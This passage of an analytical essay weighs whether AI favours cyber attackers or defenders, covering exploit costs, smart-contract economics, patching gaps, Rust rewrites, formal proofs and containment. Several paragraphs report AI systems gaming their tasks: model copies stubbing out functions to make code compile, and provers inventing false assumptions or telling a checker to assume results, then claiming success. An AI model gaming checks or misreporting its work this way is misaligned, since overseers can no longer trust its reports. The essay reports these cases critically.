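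The same model was therefore either useless or formidable in these exercises, depending on who used it. Ordinary customers can still use it to review their own source code and look for flaws, which gives small defenders help that the blocks are meant to deny attackers. This advantage lasts only while the safeguards work and no unrestricted model is as good. Heldt and colleagues' tests, in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 attacked about as well as Claude Opus 5, suggest that the second condition was already weakening.

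The cost of finding and exploiting flaws has also become public. In October OpenAI ran an unreleased cyber model on the Linux kernel for ten days. The run produced the 948 working exploits mentioned earlier, and according to Hackaday, the model found the flaws itself. Each exploit gives an ordinary user full control of the machine, so an attacker needs user access first. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per exploit. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, has historically paid $20,000 for one. A prize isn't a measure of cost, but at $1,300 each, a modest criminal group could afford several if it had the model.

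During the same ten days, other contributors patched more than 100 kernel flaws of this type and were publicly discussing about 300 more. Several groups of defenders were evidently searching the same code at once, and attackers could read the discussions.

Mosk designed his measure of exploitation to be extended as new data arrive, and the next year of data would come much closer to testing equal access. If the Glasswing firms' early work pre-empted attacks, zero-days in their products should become rarer even as attackers' models catch up. If attackers are instead learning from the many new patches, they should exploit more flaws after disclosure, with the largest increase in software whose users are slow to update.

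## Whether defenders have more resources and can use them

The Glasswing firms had a strong model, free credits to run it and engineers who could act on what it found. Premise 3 of the defenders' argument, that the defender can spend more, is easiest to believe about firms like these. For other defenders, whether it holds depends on what a search costs each side, what each side stands to gain, and whether the defender can use the result. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone cite a forecast that the world would spend $213 billion on cyberdefense in 2025, but add that companies spend very unevenly.

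### Why defense can be cheaper

A software maker searches its code for vulnerabilities once for all its users, while each attacker pays for a separate search. OpenAI's ten-day run on the Linux kernel cost about $1.2 million. If 100 companies that depend on Linux split a bill that size, each would pay $12,000, and everyone who installed the fixes would benefit. Each criminal group that wanted the same coverage would have to pay the full $1.2 million. CNAS similarly argues that defenders can pool what they know about threats, while attackers mostly have to work in secret.

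Defenders also save when an attack needs several flaws in a row. If the criminal group has one flaw in the browser's page-drawing code and one in its sandbox, a patch for either makes the pair useless. But the group keeps the other flaw, so it has to pay for only one replacement, and AI is lowering the price. Replacing one exploit a month would cost $240,000 a year at the $20,000 that the Pwn2Own contest has paid for a kernel exploit, but only $15,600 at the $1,300 that each one cost in OpenAI's run. The price should rise again as the maker removes the flaws that are easiest to find.

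Victims often have more at stake than attackers, too. In the 2017 WannaCry attack, the attackers encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment to unlock them. Murphy and Stone report that the attack caused more than $4 billion in losses and brought in about $250,000 in ransom. Together, the victims could have justified spending thousands of times more on prevention than a profit-seeking attacker could have justified spending on the attack. But nobody could spend that money on behalf of all of them, and the attackers may not have been after profit. Investigators attributed WannaCry to North Korea, whose motive is still unclear.

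### What attackers save by choosing the target

An attacker doesn't need to match the defender's total spending, because it can choose its targets and drop those that look difficult. One success can also pay for many failures. If an attack takes $10,000 of skilled labor and works 5% of the time, it is worth trying only against victims who would yield more than $200,000. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the threshold falls to $10,000, and a dental practice becomes a reasonable target. Murphy and Stone expect this to be the main effect of AI on weakly defended companies, many of which have escaped attack so far because criminals lacked the staff to attack them.

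CNAS (September 2025) argues that the cost of running AI models can favor attackers. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run, so a company can use it on every system it owns. The most capable AI models give better results the longer they run, but every hour costs money. A defender's costs therefore grow with the number of systems it has to protect, while an attacker can afford to run the best model on a few of them. CNAS compares this to the economics of human experts, which have long favored attackers.

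Suppose a company has 1,000 programs, and a thorough search of each with the newest model costs $1,000. With $200,000 to spend, the company can search 200 of them. If an attacker spends $10,000 searching ten of the programs at random, the company will not have searched about eight of those ten, even though it spent 20 times as much as the attacker.

Falling prices help the company, but only after a delay. According to CNAS, the price of any given level of AI capability has dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020. At that rate, the company could afford to search all 1,000 programs after about eight months. If a better model arrives every four months, attackers will have two newer models by then. The company's full coverage would therefore always lag about two models behind, even though it gets each model on the same day as the attackers. Equal access can thus give attackers a head start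 when a defender is short of money.

Several things weaken this conclusion. The company doesn't have to choose its 200 programs at random, and if outsiders can reach only 150 of them, its budget covers all of those with money left over. It also has to search unchanged code only once per model. CNAS expects the effect to depend on how much future models gain from longer runs, and to matter most against motivated attackers with plenty of money. It also says it gave the dangers more space because of their consequences, not necessarily because the evidence for them was stronger.

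The evidence since then is mixed. In the CWE-bench repair tests, the cheap model nearly matched the best one, which suggests that defenders can cover a lot of code at low cost. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tested AI agents on exploiting real smart-contract flaws. DeepSeek V4, a cheap model, matched GPT-5.5 on easy, single-step exploits, but on medium-difficulty exploits, which typically take several steps, it scored 36.9% to GPT-5.5's 50.5%. A company that searches everything with a cheap model would remain exposed to some of the harder attacks, though only from attackers willing to pay for a better model.

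### Break-even values for smart contracts

Smart contracts make it unusually easy to compare costs, because the program itself holds the money at risk. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built a system called A1 that gives an AI model tools to read a contract, write an exploit and test it on a copy of the blockchain. In 432 runs on 36 contracts that thieves had already robbed, A1 produced working exploits for 26. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs at an average cost of $3.59.

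They then asked who profits if attackers and defenders both have A1. Each side pays c to scan a contract, a share ρ of contracts has an exploitable flaw, and each side has an even chance of finding it first. An attacker who wins takes the full value V. The defender in this model is a bounty hunter, an outsider who reports the flaw and receives a share b of V as a reward. The expected profit per scan is

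attacker: ρV/2 − c

defender: ρbV/2 − c

With c = $3, ρ = 0.1% and b = 10%, the attacker breaks even when a flawed contract holds $6,000, and the bounty hunter when it holds $60,000. The gap widens because both can spend their winnings on more scans. An attacker who steals $100,000 can afford about 33,000 more scans, while a bounty hunter who reports the same flaw gets $10,000, enough for about 3,300.

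The dollar values are rough. Gervais and Zhou say that 95% of o3-pro's runs cost less than $3, but their own average for that model is higher. The formula also assumes that a scan never misses a flaw. If a scan costs $3.59 and succeeds 54% of the time, and each side's misses are independent of the other's, the break-even values rise to about $9,000 and $90,000. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025) quotes later research that put an exhaustive scan at $1.22, so prices have probably fallen since. None of these corrections changes the tenfold gap, which comes entirely from the 10% reward.

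That gap therefore disappears if the defender owns the contract. The owner stands to lose all of V, so under the original assumptions a scan before release is worth buying once the contract will hold $3,000, half the attacker's threshold in the two-sided race. Repair adds only about two cents to the average cost per contract, even at the $21.86 per case that Google's Gemini model cost for patching in *CyberChainBench*, because only one contract in a thousand needs a patch. Competition also raises the attackers' threshold. If ten of them race for the same flaw with equal chances, each needs a contract worth $30,000 to break even, while the owner still needs only one scan.

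Gervais and Zhou acknowledge part of this when they suggest offering A1 directly to the owners, but they also warn of an "attacker-dominated landscape" if rewards and costs stay as they are. Their warning applies to flaws that only outsiders look for. It applies much less to owners who check their own contracts before release, since contracts are often difficult to change once they are on the blockchain.

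An attacker's income can also depend heavily on one success. In the tests, one contract accounted for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million that A1 could have taken from the 26 contracts. If one contract in a thousand is flawed and a scan costs $3.59, finding 26 flawed ones would take about 26,000 scans and cost $93,000. The attacker would profit even without the largest theft, because the other 25 contracts could have yielded about $740,000 together. This estimate favors the attacker because it pools the best results of six models and leaves out competition from rivals.

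### Organizations that cannot use the help

A company that bears only a tenth of the harm from a break-in has the same weak incentive as the bounty hunter. Murphy and Stone argue that many companies are in this position. Customers suffer when criminals resell their card details or use their leaked passwords elsewhere, and the company seldom pays for that harm. The company can then rationally spend little on security, even though this is bad for everyone else.

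People who argue that companies spend too little on security rely mostly on surveys and past attacks. A 2025 British government survey found that 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 19% had given any staff security training in the past year, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. These figures cover businesses of all kinds, including many with little to steal, and businesses with an update policy may not follow it.

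The Equifax breach shows that money alone doesn't protect a company. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had an executive in charge of security, a staffed IT department and regular audits. One audit had found eight weaknesses in how the company handled updates and recommended automatic patching and a complete list of its systems. Equifax had not carried out these recommendations by March 2017, when the makers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites, announced a serious flaw. Staff installed the fix within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. The attackers stole the records of about 148 million Americans.

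A capable model could have helped Equifax by searching its network for forgotten servers. Murphy and Stone grant this, and also expect AI to help check new code and spot intruders. But they point out that each company's network is different, so somebody has to connect the AI tool to it, give it access and keep it running, and companies with too few security staff are the least able to do this. According to CNAS, a 2024 pilot study by the US government's cybersecurity agency found that AI tools for finding flaws in some cases took analysts substantial time to learn and helped them little. Today's models are much better, but the same few people still have to learn to use them.

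A hospital gains less from a better model if it cannot install the fixes the model writes. Suppose its scanner runs on an old version of Windows, the manufacturer has to approve every change, and doctors need the machine all day. A model might find a flaw in the scanner's software in an hour and write a patch in another, but the hospital would still have to wait for approval and for a time to install it. A criminal group with the same model could attack without anyone's approval. WannaCry hit hospitals in Britain's National Health Service two months after Microsoft released a patch. Finding the flaw faster would not have protected those hospitals, because the delay was in installing the patch.

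Murphy and Stone also claim that writing fixes is not what slows most organizations down. They cite Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws and reports that software makers fixed 96.9% of the flaws it found before its deadline. Makers are often slower than that, as the Glasswing firms' repair times showed, but the general argument still holds for anyone who hasn't installed a released patch.

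The paper is an argument supported by examples, and both of its main cases happened years before attackers had capable AI. It doesn't measure whether criminals now attack more small companies. In 2026, the extra disclosures from Project Glasswing did not bring a clear rise in exploited flaws, which gives some reason for patience, but that evidence covers large makers' products rather than the companies that run old products.

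### Volunteer maintainers and abandoned devices

Many programs that millions of systems depend on are maintained by a handful of volunteers or poorly funded developers. Murphy and Stone warn that an attacker with a large budget for running models can come to know one small part of such a program better than its maintainers do. Free access to the same model doesn't remove this advantage, because volunteers run out of time before they run out of computing. If a maintainer has five hours a week for security and each report takes two hours to check, answer and fix, the project can handle about 130 reports a year. If a model finds 500 flaws, most of them have to wait, and an attacker's model would find some of those too.

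Volunteer projects have an advantage over ordinary organizations because rich companies use their code. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a free database program built into many products, and the flaw was fixed before it reached a release. Companies like Google gain from such work even when they don't own the program, so premise 3 can hold for a volunteer project whose users fund its security. Such help works best when bug reports come with tested patches, like those the Arizona State team sent for the Linux kernel. Nobody has the same reason to look after an obscure library that only small companies use.

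A device whose maker has stopped supporting it has no defender who can issue updates. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL had a simple fix in 2014, but OpenSSL was built into industrial controllers and network equipment. Their owners had to wait for each manufacturer to build and test an update. That took weeks, and the update never came if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

When no one patches a device, a better model can only add to the flaws that attackers can use. If today's model can exploit 20 flaws in an abandoned router and the next model can exploit 10 more, attackers have 30. If models stopped improving today, the number would stay at 20. The owner can still use AI to learn that the router is dangerous, then replace or disconnect it.

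### Whether defenders adjust when threats rise

One reply is that defenders will spend more once attacks become more common. Forecasts of disaster often assume that attacks will keep increasing while defenses stay the same. But if a new kind of attack threatens to cost a bank $10 million a year and a $1 million system would stop it, the bank will buy the system and spend $1 million instead of losing $10 million. As potential losses grow, more countermeasures become worth buying. On this view, the balance between attack and defense tends to return to roughly where it was.

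Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, an essay about war and whether AI could defeat humanity, argues from history that the balance between offense and defense is usually stable. His evidence includes a long record of deaths in armed conflict, which shows no lasting trend despite enormous changes in weapons. A blog response, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, gives several reasons to find that record less reassuring, and three of them also apply to software.

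The balance is between a particular attacker and a particular defender, so total deaths do not measure it. Total cybercrime losses could likewise stay stable while browsers become safer and clinics become easier to attack. A temporary advantage can also do lasting harm. A conquered state gains nothing from defenses its neighbors build later, nor does a small company bankrupted by an attack benefit from next year's security tools. Tabarrok expected attackers to develop defenses because rivals would soon copy their weapons. The response objects that an AI might not share the human weaknesses it exploited. Criminal groups similarly don't run hospitals, so they have no reason to protect them from their own methods.

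The adjustment argument also assumes that an affordable countermeasure exists and that whoever can buy it would bear the losses from an attack. Suppose a breach would do $50 million of harm, $5 million of it to the company, and cheaper attacks raise the yearly chance of a breach from 1% to 10%. Total expected harm rises from $500,000 to $5 million a year, but the company's share rises only from $50,000 to $500,000. A defense that prevented the breach for $1 million a year would be worthwhile for society, but the company would not buy it because it would cost more than the company would save.

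Even a company with the right incentives needs time to improve its security. Surveys and the history of Equifax suggest that companies spend more on security after an attack. Equifax failed to complete a modernization plan in the two years before its breach, and replaced its leaders and rebuilt its security division only afterward. Murphy and Stone cite a 2014 study of health care by Kwon and Johnson, in which voluntary investment before any attack was the strongest sign of good results. Murphy and Stone also expect a shortage of trained staff if many companies are attacked at once and all try to hire the same people.

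AI might ease that shortage by doing some of the work, which is the best reason to expect faster adjustment than in the past. It would help more with work it can do itself, such as reading code, than with work that requires a hospital to switch off its scanner.

### Large makers, ordinary organizations and unmaintained systems

Premise 3 mostly holds for large software makers. They can spread the cost of a search for vulnerabilities over all their users, they bear enough of the harm to justify the spending, and they have engineers to make the repairs. They are limited by their engineers' time, as shown by the growing share of Firefox's work that goes to security fixes. The premise is less certain when the attacker is a state, which does not need an attack to be profitable and can keep searching long after a criminal group would have given up.

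Whether ordinary organizations can use defenders' resources depends on how much of their software someone else maintains. A dental practice that works in an automatically updated browser and keeps its records with a large cloud company gets most of that company's protection without hiring anyone. A hospital or factory that runs old or custom software has to install updates itself, and equal access to a better model probably leaves it worse off until it can install fixes faster.

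Equal access to frontier AI leaves unmaintained systems worse off, because attackers can use it and no one is using it to defend them. Spending money could still help, but only if it goes toward replacing or isolating these systems.

So defenders can win at large makers without winning elsewhere, and the makers' success can even leave others worse off. Criminals may follow Mosk's outside researchers to easier targets, and each patch to a widely used library also shows attackers a flaw that remains in every abandoned device built on an earlier copy.

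## Proof, safer languages and containment: defenses that do not depend on the attacker's skill

Patches remove flaws one at a time, so a better model can keep finding new ones as long as any remain. Other defenses remove a whole kind of flaw at once. If the browser's image code cannot write outside its own memory, a criminal group cannot make it do so, however capable its model. This is the strongest reply to the claim that defenders need a capability plateau.

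In the model of repeated jumps, average exposure was (J + C) × T, where J and C are the numbers of flaws that better models and new code bring within reach each month, and T is the number of months that only the attacker has each flaw. Faster patching shortens T. Removing a kind of flaw lowers J and C, and the reduction holds for every later model. Suppose that 600 of the browser's 1,000 flaws are memory errors like the oversized picture. If the company makes such errors impossible, no future model can find any of the 600, and new code adds no more of them. The other 400 still come within reach jump by jump, so the company is still exposed, but to fewer flaws.

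### Memory-safe languages

In C and C++, the languages used to write most browsers and operating systems, programmers must write their own checks that data, such as an image, fits in the memory reserved for it. If they forget a check, the program still runs. They must also track when each piece of memory is free for reuse. If a program keeps using memory after releasing it, it may read data that an attacker has since put there.

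A memory-safe language takes over both jobs. In Rust, the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that could use memory after giving it up. Where a size isn't known until the program runs, the compiler adds a check that stops the program before a write goes out of bounds. The oversized picture then crashes the image code, which can still knock a service offline but doesn't let the attacker run instructions.

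A video-handling routine in the Linux kernel shows why rewriting code in a safer language beats patching it. The routine had two flaws of the same kind, in 2008 and 2024, and attackers used the second to unlock phones. The 2008 patch fixed the first mistake but left the code in the language that allowed the next. Because of the two flaws, Runtime Verification, which sells proofs of software, chose the routine as a test case for rewriting old code in Rust.

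Until recently, cost was the obstacle to rewriting large programs in safer languages. Mozilla helped to pioneer Rust but wrote in April 2026 that it could not stop everything to rewrite decades of C++. In July, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) reported a rewrite of 535,496 lines in 11 days. Bun, which Sumner created, runs JavaScript programs outside a browser. It was originally written in Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer, much as C does. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices and thinks three engineers would have needed a year. At that rate, about 31 cents a line, rewriting a ten-million-line program would cost about $3 million, if the method worked at that size.

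Sumner first spent three hours working out rules with Claude for translating Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of the model then translated every file and worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, while two other copies reviewed each change for mistakes. At one point the copies replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins to make the code compile, and Sumner had to change the instructions. The work ended when the program passed its existing tests on six platforms. Those tests make more than a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in, and few old programs have anything like them.

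Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and whose unreleased model did much of the work. Even if his report is accurate, it is evidence more about cost and stability than security. The tests check that Bun behaves as before, and nobody counted exploitable flaws in the two versions. The 128 bugs that the new version fixes range from crashes to wrongly colored help text. A line-by-line translation also carries over any mistake in the program's logic, and this one introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed.

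Bun is also still not fully memory-safe. About 4% of its Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler's guarantees are weaker, and it still relies on large C and C++ components, including its JavaScript engine. The compiler accepted new code that passed memory to a C library and then released it while the library was still using it. A copy of Claude caught the bug in review.

One of the 19 errors shows a benefit of the change. The new version set a limit too low, which exposed an old counting mistake copied from the Zig code. The Rust program stopped, whereas the Zig program, as Bun's team built it for Mac and Linux, would have written past the end of its memory.

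Every Rust program also depends on Rust's standard library, which contains unsafe code. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that an effort to prove parts of the library free of memory errors found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, but found incorrect documentation and some arithmetic operations that returned wrong results. Volunteers and researchers have so far written proofs for only some of the library's functions.

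Memory-safe code can still compute the wrong thing. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a Rust version of an encryption component that could write later bytes over earlier ones when a program asked for output in several pieces. Two new encryption standards use the component that way. The developers found the error independently by comparing the component's output with that of another version.

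### Proof that code meets its specification

Formal verification can rule out that kind of mistake too. It starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, such as "for every picture, the function writes only inside its buffer and the copy equals the original". A proof, written in a formal language, then shows that the code meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Testing tries only some pictures, but the proof covers every possible one, including those that only a future model would find.

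Proving software correct used to take a prohibitive amount of work. The seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of C. Its proofs run to about 165,000 lines, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026). *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) puts the work at 22 person-years. Adding one feature later took about a person-year of re-verification. A browser that ships a new version every two weeks could not be developed this way.

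AI suits this work because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A model can propose a hundred wrong proofs and waste only time, since the checker rejects them. With a proof checker, defenders can see immediately whether they have succeeded, just as attackers can when an exploit works.

The results have improved quickly. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, cites a 2025 study by Qin and colleagues in which AI proved 38% of a sample of theorems about a file system. A year later, AI systems were proving whole libraries:

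| Software | Who wrote the proofs | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | People | 22 person-years |
| curve25519-dalek, an encryption library used by the Signal messaging app | People | Three people, five months |
| The same library | AI, starting from a supplied specification and basic theorems | 11.4 hours, $467 |
| FrodoKEM, an encryption method | AI, which also wrote the code | About six hours of human supervision |

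The curve25519-dalek result comes from Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*. The comparison favors the AI because it was given the top-level specification and a trusted library of mathematical facts. Sun and colleagues also had it verify the portable version of chacha20, another encryption library. Nobody had verified that version before, so the AI had no earlier proof to imitate.

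FrodoKEM is one of many programs in *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026). AI agents wrote about 76,000 lines of security software and proved all of it free of crashes and memory errors, but they proved correct results for only a few parts, such as the common encryption method AES. Philipp, who works for a German security company, estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less supervision than verification by hand. The estimate rests on one comparison with a junior developer's six weeks of work, and he calls it illustrative only.

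Encryption code is also a favorable case because the programs are short, follow published standards and interact little with other code. Browsers have many parts that run at the same time or share memory, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that most earlier tests of AI proof-writing left out programs with these features.

### Where proofs stop protecting

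A proof checker cannot verify that the specification itself is correct. In Philipp's FrodoKEM code, one step was correct only for the smallest of the standard's settings. The checker accepted every proof, and only published test values for the larger settings exposed the mistake. In his version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, the agent swapped two inputs to the encryption keys. No proof covered their order, and the error surfaced when the program could not communicate with someone else's SSH software. Both mistakes caused visible failures, but a missing rule about who may read a file would not, so an attacker might be the first to notice it.

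An AI system may also claim to have proved something it has not. An early version of Sun and colleagues' system reported that it had finished 97.1% of the work on curve25519-dalek. An audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on assumptions the AI had invented, ten of them false for some inputs, and that another five had broken proofs elsewhere. Telling the AI not to do this had not worked, so the researchers built automatic checks that reject such proofs. Philipp's agent once told the checker to assume the results it could not prove, then reported success. Anyone who reads that code is "verified" therefore needs to know who set the specification and what the proof assumes.

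The proof checker can also be wrong. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug in Lean, a widely used proof checker, that made a very short, invalid proof of the theorem appear correct. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. A model rewarded for every accepted proof could stumble on such bugs without anyone intending it.

More often, the bugs are in code the proof doesn't cover. Ten AI agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a compression program whose central theorem states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes 105 million fuzzing runs that Claude carried out against it. The runs found no memory errors in the program's Lean code, which is remarkable for this kind of software. They did find one in the C++ code that supports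 every Lean program, and a 156-byte file could trigger it. They also found a crash in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had tried to prove correct.

Random testing of CompCert, a compiler with a proven core, had shown the same pattern in 2011. It found no bugs in the proven optimization stages but did find some in the unproven front end. kirancodes.me recalls this as the precedent for lean-zip. A stronger attacker gains nothing from searching the proven part, so it makes sense to search everything around it, and a better model helps with that.

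Some attacks work even when the software is correct. An encryption routine can take slightly longer for some keys than for others, and an attacker who measures the delays can work out the key. Philipp checked for this with testing tools because his proofs did not cover timing. Meltdown, a hardware flaw that researchers disclosed in 2018, let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read memory reserved for the operating system, even if the operating system contained no mistake. The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as documented.

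### Containment

Containment accepts that some part of a system will fall and limits what the attacker can reach from there, as Firefox's sandbox does.

How much containment depends on the attacker's skill varies with what enforces it. Ordinary barriers are software with flaws of their own, and Firefox 159 alone fixed 13 flaws that let an attacker out of the sandbox. Stacking several such barriers helps less than it seems. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each of three independent barriers, the chance of passing all three is under 1%. If a better model raises each chance to 60%, the chance of passing all three rises to 22%.

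A barrier between programs that is small enough to prove correct does not weaken as models improve, apart from hardware leaks and mistakes in the specification. seL4 is such a barrier. An unproven driver or an old application can run on top of it, and a flaw in one need not expose the others. Philipp's AI-written messaging program runs in a similar way on Muen, a small kernel that separates programs, without an ordinary operating system underneath. There is less evidence that AI lowers the cost of containment than that it lowers the cost of proofs. Donaldson's project, Keystone, is to use AI to build proven software for serving AI models, including the separation between different customers' requests, but it has only just begun.

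The simplest form of containment is to leave out network connections a machine doesn't need. If a hospital's old scanner can exchange messages with only one image server, an attacker on the internet cannot reach it directly, however many flaws the scanner has. The attacker must first compromise the server or the person who runs it.

Safer code protects least against attacks on people. An attacker who has a real password or talks an employee into sending money doesn't need a software flaw. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-driven attacks on people were already happening on a large scale, while most AI-driven attacks on software remained in the laboratory. It cites studies reporting rises of 135% in social engineering (tricking people) and 260% in voice phishing since ChatGPT came into use, although such counts can't separate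 AI's share from other causes. AI-driven attacks on software have since happened outside the laboratory too, as the PaperCut campaign showed. Containment still limits the damage from attacks on people, because an attacker gains less from a stolen account that can open ten patient files a day than from one that can copy them all.

### New code arrives faster

AI that can rewrite half a million lines of code in 11 days can also write that much new code. In the exposure formula, C is the amount of new code times the number of reachable flaws per line. If AI triples the amount of code, reachable flaws per line have to fall by two thirds to keep C the same. Safe languages and proofs lower the flaws per line, but it is unclear whether ordinary AI-written code will use them.

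The measurements from carefully checked projects are fairly encouraging. Bun has 19 known errors in about 780,000 lines of Rust, or one per 41,000 lines, though this counts errors of all kinds and only those that somebody happened to notice. Since the rewrite, 100 billion automatic test runs of Bun's file-reading code have led to around 15 further fixes. Outside tests caught Philipp's defects, which had passed every proof. These projects had experts, large test suites and several layers of review, so their results are probably at the good end of the range.

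At the other end, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier, 2026) describes programs that an AI writes on demand for one person or company, who may delete them after use. Schneier thinks these programs are now generally full of vulnerabilities, because AI models learned from insecure code and the people requesting the programs don't understand security. He still expects new software to favor defenders eventually, if AI learns to write and check code reliably.

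Schneier also thinks the variety of instant programs offers protection. An attacker usually has no copy of such a program to study, some programs vanish within hours, and a flaw in one exposes only one victim. That protection weakens as models improve, because it depends on the attacker having to search for flaws separately for each victim, and better models make those searches easier. Many instant programs will also stay in use for years, as Schneier notes, and they probably share the same free libraries.

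Mozilla's worry about programs that outgrow human understanding applies to rewrites too. Sumner kept Bun's new code close to the old so that his team could follow it, but he did not read all of the million lines that the rewrite added. Proof partly addresses this problem, because people need to understand the specification but can rely on a checker to verify the code. The specification for an encryption standard might be a few pages. Nobody has written one for a whole browser, and it might be nearly as hard to follow as the browser itself. Donaldson also suspects that reliance on AI will leave fewer people with deep expertise, and such people will be needed most to review specifications.

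### Which parts could favor defenders while models keep improving

| Part of the attack surface | Defense that does not depend on the attacker's skill | What a better model can still find |
|---|---|---|
| Code that reads pictures, archives and messages | A memory-safe language, with proofs for the core | Flaws in unsafe blocks and old C libraries, crashes |
| Encryption routines | Proof against a published standard | Timing leaks, misuse by the surrounding program |
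| Walls between programs | A small proven kernel | Hardware leaks, permissions set too widely |
| Rules about who may do what | Proof, if somebody has written the rules down | Every rule that nobody thought of |
| Old software that nobody maintains | Disconnection or replacement | Nearly everything still connected |
| Employees and passwords | Narrow limits on each account | New ways to deceive people |

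The first three rows could become defense-dominant without a plateau. Their programs are fairly small, it is clear what they should do, and AI has already cut the cost of rewriting or proving some of them by a large factor. They also include many of the places where attackers' data first enters a system. For large software makers, the main work left is to extend these methods from encryption libraries to messier, concurrent code. No published result yet covers anything the size of a browser.

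Rules about who may do what are harder to secure, because the flaw is often a gap in what the designers intended. The Glasswing firms' disclosures of such flaws rose about as fast as those of memory errors, so better models do find them. The objection from rising capability still applies to these flaws, because defenders will have to search again with each new model and a head start will still help.

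Old software could in principle be protected as well as new software, but its owners are often the organizations least able to rewrite or isolate it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* says that proofs for all software may become realistic for some well-equipped companies, but doubts that this will help most others.

Attackers will respond by switching to other methods. If breaking into a company through its browsers would cost $1 million and deceiving an employee costs $5,000, proving the browser's code correct does nothing for that company in the short run. It does limit the scale of attacks, because one exploit for a popular browser can reach millions of people before anybody notices, while a deceived employee usually gives access to one organization. But proofs about software don't make people harder to fool, and AI is making it cheaper to repeat attacks that deceive employees.
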